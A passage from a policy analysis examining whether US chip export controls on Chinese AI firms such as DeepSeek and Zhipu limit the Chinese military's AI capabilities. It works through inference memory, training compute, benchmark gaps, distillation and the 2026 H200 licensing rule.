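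The commission's evidence on military demand may not be independent of WireScreen's collection, either. It covers PLA-linked requests for A100s, H100s, H800s and H200s from 2019 to 2025, according to 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告：中國自製晶片難滿足軍方需求 仍求輝達AI晶片*. WireScreen's collection covers the same years.

Nvidia has a financial interest in the dispute. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, and said in November that it had stopped shipping them. It has not published the figures behind its "millions to spare" claim. Whether the claim is true depends on how heavily the PLA uses its models and how many chips Huawei can make.

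### Officers who ask and agents that never stop

A few officers asking questions put little load on a server. The chips must read the model's weights to generate a token, but one reading can serve many conversations at once. Until the server nears its limits, serving a hundred users therefore takes only a little more chip time than serving ten.

Memory sets one of those limits. The chips have to keep intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. For DeepSeek's Llama-based 70-billion-parameter model, the amount per token is

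80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a "key" and a "value") × 2 bytes ≈ 328,000 bytes

where a "head" is one of the parallel parts of a layer that look back over the text. An eight-chip Ascend server with 512 GB has about 372 GB left once it has loaded this model at 16 bits. The table shows how many users fit into that space, ignoring overheads.

| What each user is doing | Tokens held in memory | Memory per user | Users per server |
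|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a short question | 1,000 | 0.33 GB | About 1,100 |
| Discussing a long report | 20,000 | 6.6 GB | 56 |
| Running an agent on a large task | 100,000 | 33 GB | 11 |

The server would become uncomfortably slow long before it held 1,100 conversations, but the difference between the first and last rows is real. An agent that fixes software or searches intelligence files accumulates instructions, documents and the results of its earlier steps, and must keep most of them available.

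Agents also work without breaks. An officer who asks 20 questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each uses 10,000 tokens of output. An agent writing 20 tokens a second all day produces 1.7 million, as much as about 170 such officers. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) cites a report by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that agents are already causing an exponential surge in token use in China, where civilian companies are seeing the effect. Inspur profits from demand for servers, but the calculation above supports the claim that agents greatly increase token use.

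The PLA has about two million members. If 100,000 of them each had one agent working on a large task at the same time, the military would need some 9,000 of these servers, or 73,000 Ascend chips. It would need fewer for shorter tasks. DeepSeek's own large models would also reduce the need in one respect, because compression cuts the memory they use for each conversation to about a fifth. No public record suggests that the PLA runs agents on nearly this scale, but the May 2026 request for four families of models to build agents on an internal network suggests that its needs will grow.

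### Sold-out chips

Huawei can't make enough Ascend chips even for its existing customers. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August 2026 that the 910C had sold out and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200s. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei acknowledged in September that supply was falling short of demand. It also shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese buyers wanted more than it could supply (Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

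Huawei also moved up the launch of the training version of its next-generation Ascend 960 by nine months. The earlier launch will help less than it seems to if factories still limit how many chips Huawei can get made.

The shortage is partly due to Huawei's success, as customers who used to wait for Nvidia's chips now wait for Huawei's. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China.

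Nvidia's claim that the Chinese military has enough domestic chips could still be correct. Twenty servers for a command staff are a small order for Huawei, and the state could put military buyers ahead of civilian ones. Millions of chips would be harder to find, because the leading product has sold out. Buying tens of thousands of chips for military AI agents would leave fewer for DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both committed to running more of their models on Chinese chips.

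Better software can get more work out of a limited supply of chips. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its software for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said its own operations had shown that Ascend could deliver inference to the highest standard (Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Developers had built most such software around Nvidia's CUDA, so users of Huawei's chips had to spend time adapting it. A contractor that installs DeepSeek for the PLA can now download DeepInfer and copy it onto a closed network along with the model.

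## Whether chip limits on civilian AI companies also limit the military

A PLA unit can run a finished model on a few servers, but a company first has to train that model on thousands of chips. Supporters of chip export controls therefore argue that restricting sales to civilian companies such as DeepSeek also restrains China's military. They reason that chips limit how much training Chinese companies can do, that training limits how good the companies' best models are, and that the PLA, which takes its best general-purpose models from these companies, becomes more capable as the models improve. The argument depends on each of these steps holding.

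There is good evidence that Chinese AI companies are short of chips and that the PLA wants their models, but much less evidence about how far the shortage has held the models back or how much that affects the PLA.

### CSET's case

In April 2026, as a House committee prepared to discuss bills that would tighten chip controls, McFaul and Bresnick argued that slowing China's commercial AI companies will eventually slow the PLA's adoption of advanced AI too. As far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. Many of those models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips, and PLA units request the models for cyber training, data analysis and drone control.

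The argument is strongest for buyers who expect to upgrade, such as the unit in Anhui, whose cyber range will improve only as fast as China's commercial models do. It does not require DeepSeek to cooperate with the military, or any American chip to reach a military laboratory.

Probasco and colleagues reach the same conclusion from earlier procurement records, arguing that looser controls would help the PLA with AI for command, intelligence and targeting. Neither study estimates the size of the effect. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that American policymakers don't fully know how much the PLA gains from American computing.

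### Twenty years on sixteen chips

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the company's paper on V3. Nvidia designed the H800 for China as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and sold it there legally until the United States extended its controls in 2023. The PLA laboratory that wanted to work with DeepSeek-70B requested sixteen H100s, each of which calculates about as fast as an H800.

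2,788,000 hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

2,788,000 hours ÷ 16 chips = 174,250 hours, or 19.9 years

Twenty years is an optimistic estimate, because sixteen H100s have only 1.3 terabytes of memory. Training a model of V3's size takes almost 11 terabytes, by the rule of 16 bytes per parameter.

The difference is greater for larger models. Luong gives the amount of computing used to train the largest American and Chinese models of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The table is based on the assumption that chips would work as efficiently on those models as they did on V3.

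| Model | Training operations | Time on 2,048 chips | Time on 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 57 days | 20 years | About 320 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 months | 90 years | About 1,450 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 years | 3,000 years | About 48,000 |

The sixteen chips were for only one laboratory, though, and the PLA as a whole has many more. The last column better shows what the PLA could do. About 320 chips would fill forty ordinary servers, and a military with China's budget could surely obtain that many. The PLA's contract with the computing company Paratera might buy two million chip-hours, or 70 percent of the amount used to train V3.

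The PLA would still find it hard to reproduce V3. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. Experiments use most of the computing at many leading developers, according to testimony to Congress from the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to President Trump (Mahmood 2026, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). The PLA would also need DeepSeek's training data and engineers as good as DeepSeek's. Data and engineers are probably bigger obstacles than chips for a model from late 2024, but a lack of chips alone would stop the PLA from training a model the size of Grok 4.

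### What Chinese developers say they lack

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent them abroad. On November 19, 2026, a new US rule began requiring a license for chips in foreign data centers that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

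Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba also warned of possible effects on its data centers abroad. Such warnings could be excuses for late models. However, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies had been trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule came out, which suggests that they did not have enough chips at home.

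The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that rented overseas chips could make up about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If the new rule removed all of that computing, and companies cut every use of chips equally, a training run planned for four months would take six. Companies could instead protect their training runs by cutting other uses, for instance by serving fewer customers.

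DeepSeek admitted in April that it lacked the chips to offer its best new model, V4 Pro, to most customers, according to Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). That shortage does not directly affect a PLA unit, which can download V4 Pro and run it on its own servers. But the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at 8 bits each it would need four eight-chip Ascend servers, twice as many as R1 needs.

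### The chips behind DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek has named the chips it used to train V3 but not those it used for V4. McGuire reports that US officials say the company used smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow into China. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Sun says DeepSeek has also trained partly on Huawei chips, according to *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg broadcast. Both accounts could be true, since a developer can use different chips for different stages of training.

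If the officials are right, the company whose models the PLA requests most often obtained some of Nvidia's best chips despite the controls. The controls may still have made those chips scarce and expensive. EconoTimes reports a researcher's estimate that China's domestic AI computing is split roughly equally among Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips and smuggled ones. The figure for smuggling is especially uncertain.

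Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. The apparent decline since then could mean that enforcement improved or that smugglers got better at hiding. But prices for controlled chips inside China have risen, which suggests a real shortage. Growing demand would also raise prices.

### How far behind Chinese models are

If the shortage holds Chinese developers back, their models should trail American ones, and they do. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the best American models. It used nine benchmarks and a statistical method from school testing, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

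*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI scores models' abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58 percent of the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

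DeepSeek puts the lag at three to six months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included unpublished ones that developers cannot prepare for. The gap varies a lot by subject.

| Subject and benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
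| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

Some reports describe a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures compare test scores, which bunch together when a test becomes easy for every model. For example, V4 Pro was only three points behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics but eight months behind overall.

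Moonshot's Kimi K3 is stronger evidence against a steady gap. In July it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until a month earlier, in a popular chatbot ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the American lead might have collapsed. But the ranking is based on which answers people prefer, which is a poor guide to performance on long, difficult tasks. After K3 came out, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3's cyber skills, which suggests that the gap remained at least in hacking.

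It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to chip controls, because nobody can observe how good DeepSeek's models would be without them. McGuire credits the controls with helping to create the American lead and argues that closing the loopholes could extend that lead to years. But Chinese developers also have less money. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion (another estimate for China is $98 billion).

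### Nvidia's help with efficiency

Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation to train as Qwen3-Max, yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Efficiency is part of the reason. DeepSeek's V3 did about as well on many tests as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 chip-hours to train that model, eleven times what DeepSeek used for V3.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on January 28, 2026, about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek. He said Nvidia's own records showed that its staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency by designing algorithms, software and hardware to work together (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). He argued that this let DeepSeek get nearly frontier performance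 out of weaker chips and undermined the chip controls.

The letter is good evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek, since it quotes Nvidia's records, but it does not separate Nvidia's contribution from DeepSeek's own engineering. For military use, Moolenaar relies on the Jamestown and FDD studies, so the letter adds no new evidence. He also concedes that in 2024, when Nvidia helped, there was no public indication that DeepSeek supplied the military, and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer.

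Nvidia responded that China's military has plenty of domestic chips, according to The Standard. But the PLA's own supply of chips has no bearing on Moolenaar's point, which was that the PLA benefits from chips that DeepSeek used.

Gains in efficiency weaken the case for chip controls only somewhat, because a company that learns to train a model with half the computing power can use the other half to train a better one. It still benefits from every additional chip. American developers find similar savings and can also use the methods that DeepSeek publishes. McGuire thinks China and the United States are largely keeping pace in efficiency. If so, the American advantage in chips still matters.

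As efficiency improves, any given level of ability takes less computing power each year, for both sides. Chip controls can therefore only briefly delay the PLA from getting a model that summarizes reports well. They matter more where the PLA needs a model as good as its opponent's.

### Distillation as a substitute for chips

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by training on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that all the leading American laboratories have accused Chinese companies of distillation, and that US agencies had accused six companies by September 2026. Analysts told her that distillation was not the only explanation for China's progress.

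Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. It says Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, attributes all the exchanges to DeepSeek, but Mahmood reports that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them.

The exchanges contain far less text than a full training run uses. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. The answers can still be very valuable in the last stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to write code or use tools. But the developer has to start with a strong model, which takes chips to build.

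Mahmood argues that distillation may explain why Chinese models consistently stay a few months behind American ones, since developers can't copy a model before it exists. This is possible, but the lag would look similar if Chinese engineers were reading American papers or waiting longer for chips.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and other means. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to reduce. If they are right, chip controls address only part of the problem, and the PLA will go on benefiting from American models until the laboratories get better at spotting bulk collection.

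### Zhipu as a hard case

Zhipu fits the argument least well. It has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so it cannot legally buy advanced American chips without a license. McFaul and Bresnick note that it has reportedly trained models on Huawei's chips instead. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 nevertheless reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents in June 2026, and that model's successor became the most cyber-capable open-weight model CAISI had seen.

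If Zhipu built those models entirely on Huawei chips, a company can come within about half a year of the frontier without Nvidia. That would seriously weaken the case for chip controls without defeating it, because Zhipu might have done even better with Nvidia's chips, and its success would not mean that Huawei can supply every other Chinese developer.

The public evidence does not show which chips Zhipu used for either model. Reports that Zhipu trained on Huawei chips could mean that it trained one small model on them, or did part of the training for a larger one. A company on the Entity List can also rent chips through intermediaries or buy smuggled ones.

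In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, had delayed its next model because of the latest US restrictions. Those restrictions mainly affect access to American chips outside China, so the delay suggests that Zhipu still depended partly on foreign computing. A company that trained only on Huawei chips in China would not lose access to chips, although it might face more competition for Huawei's output as other developers turned to it. This is weak evidence, since EconoTimes was summarizing a broadcast that cited other reporting.

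### Models the PLA can already download

No export rule can take back a published model, so new restrictions can affect only models that developers have yet to train or release.

Chip limits also take a long time to affect the military. A rule that cuts the supply of chips in November 2026 might delay a model due in spring 2027. A contractor would normally take three to six months to install that model, so the delay might not affect a command staff until late 2027.

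Even if every Chinese laboratory closed, the PLA could still download new open-weight models from American and European developers, as the researchers behind ChatBIT did with Llama. Meta reported using about 7 million H100 hours to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, two and a half times the computing that went into V3, and limits on China's chips never applied to that training. DeepSeek used one of these Llama models to make the version that the military hospital probably runs.

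In 2026, however, the best open-weight models are Chinese. A PLA cyber unit that fell back on foreign open-weight models would therefore be using worse ones, so controls that slowed Chinese developers would still hurt it to some degree.

The controls may have helped the PLA if the chip shortage pushed Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, since published weights are the PLA's cheapest way of getting good models. Publishing weights lets a company reach users it lacks the chips to serve itself. Luong leaves open whether the companies did so because they preferred openness or because they had to adapt to limits such as a lack of chips.

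### What the H200 rule can and cannot stop

In January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip more powerful than the H800s DeepSeek used for V3. The government used to refuse such sales by default. It now decides case by case, under conditions set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In the bureau's announcement, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

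The seller must certify that the sale does not break the rules against military users and uses. The buyer must screen its customers so that barred organizations cannot use the chips over the internet, and the seller must list remote users from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory tests samples of the chips before they leave the United States. The total number of chips sold to China may not exceed half the number of the same chips sold for use in the United States.

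These conditions could stop a PLA laboratory from buying H200s through an honest dealer or renting time on them from a careful data center, but not from using models that others train on the chips. Suppose a civilian company buys 2,000 H200s under a license, trains a model for two months and publishes the weights. A military contractor then downloads the weights and installs them on Huawei servers in a closed network. The PLA has not bought, rented or used an H200, and everything the seller and the company certified remains true.

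Moolenaar argues in his letter that sales to supposedly civilian Chinese buyers will "inevitably result in a violation" of the military restrictions. This reading of the rule is doubtful, because downloading a model is different from getting access to the chips that trained it. His claim that the restrictions do not prevent what happened with DeepSeek is stronger, and he asked the Commerce Department for guidance that would prevent similar cases.

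It is hard to see what such guidance could require that would work, short of refusing the sales. The department could make buyers promise not to publish the weights of models trained on H200s. That would close the easiest route for the PLA, but the department would have difficulty checking which chips a company had used to train each model. The company could also still serve the military directly, and Chinese law might oblige it to. A reliable barrier would probably require ending H200 exports to China altogether, and Moolenaar writes that strict enforcement would be worthwhile even if it had that result.

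DeepSeek was not on the Entity List as of June 2026, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), so it could apply to buy H200s through a supplier. Officials could still refuse a license on the ground that DeepSeek helps the military.

If the aim is to slow the PLA indirectly, the cap on volume matters more than the military certification, because it limits how much computing power Chinese companies can get. But the cap is half of American sales of a popular chip, which is still a very large number. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026. If they had all been H200s at $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, which on paper could repeat V3's training in a day and a half. Those shipments have since stopped, but Chinese companies can still train models on the chips they already have.

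### Where a worse model would hurt

The value of chip limits to the United States depends on what the PLA wants a model for. Luong points out that small models can match large ones on some tasks, and Horowitz argues that military power will depend on "good-enough" systems that a country can deploy quickly and widely. Most known PLA projects, such as those for translation and medical records, fit this description.

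Hacking is the clearest exception, because small gains in reliability matter so much there. It was V4 Pro's weakest subject in CAISI's results. Agents that write software also have to get many steps right in a row. An extra delay of six months could matter for both uses.

For many other uses, the PLA's slowness in adopting models probably causes longer delays than the chip controls do. A unit has to get its data into usable form, connect the model to its systems, train its staff and decide how much to trust the answers. If this takes two years, an eight-month delay in the release of the newest model makes little difference. If the PLA learns to adopt models faster, the quality of the newest one will matter more.

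Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao said American restrictions had affected research at his NUDT center "to some degree," a rare account of the controls' effect from inside the PLA. He added that the researchers were determined to narrow the gap, the Taipei Times reported. He had reasons to play down the damage, so his admission of some damage is credible. But he spoke in 2024, before R1 came out, and about his own researchers. His remark supports the view that restrictions hurt laboratories that need chips themselves, but it is weak evidence about units that download finished models.

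### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

A ban on foreign chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic ones, and the revenue helps Chinese manufacturers improve. Tencent's Lau expects all Chinese developers to depend on domestic chips in the long run and says the industry is "progressing very fast". Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) also think the latest restrictions give Beijing more reason to speed up domestic chip development. If they are right, controls that weaken the PLA's models in 2027 could leave it with a better and more secure supply of chips some years later.

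However, Beijing was already pushing for domestic chips. It has told laboratories to limit their use of foreign chips, and some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, often for data centers with domestic chips. China would probably continue this push even if the United States sold it every chip it wanted, because American policy could change again. The controls are responsible only for any acceleration they cause, which nobody has measured.

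Money and determination also do not quickly produce more chips. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Sun thinks domestic chips can handle some inference but that training the best models still requires the most advanced processors. She expects the gap with American companies to widen over the next two years as they install newer Nvidia chips. Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, which will help test her view. The company expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to return to its earlier pace only in 2028.

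The PLA may benefit from the switch to Huawei chips before civilian developers do. It prefers domestic hardware, and it mostly needs chips for inference, where Huawei's are most competitive.
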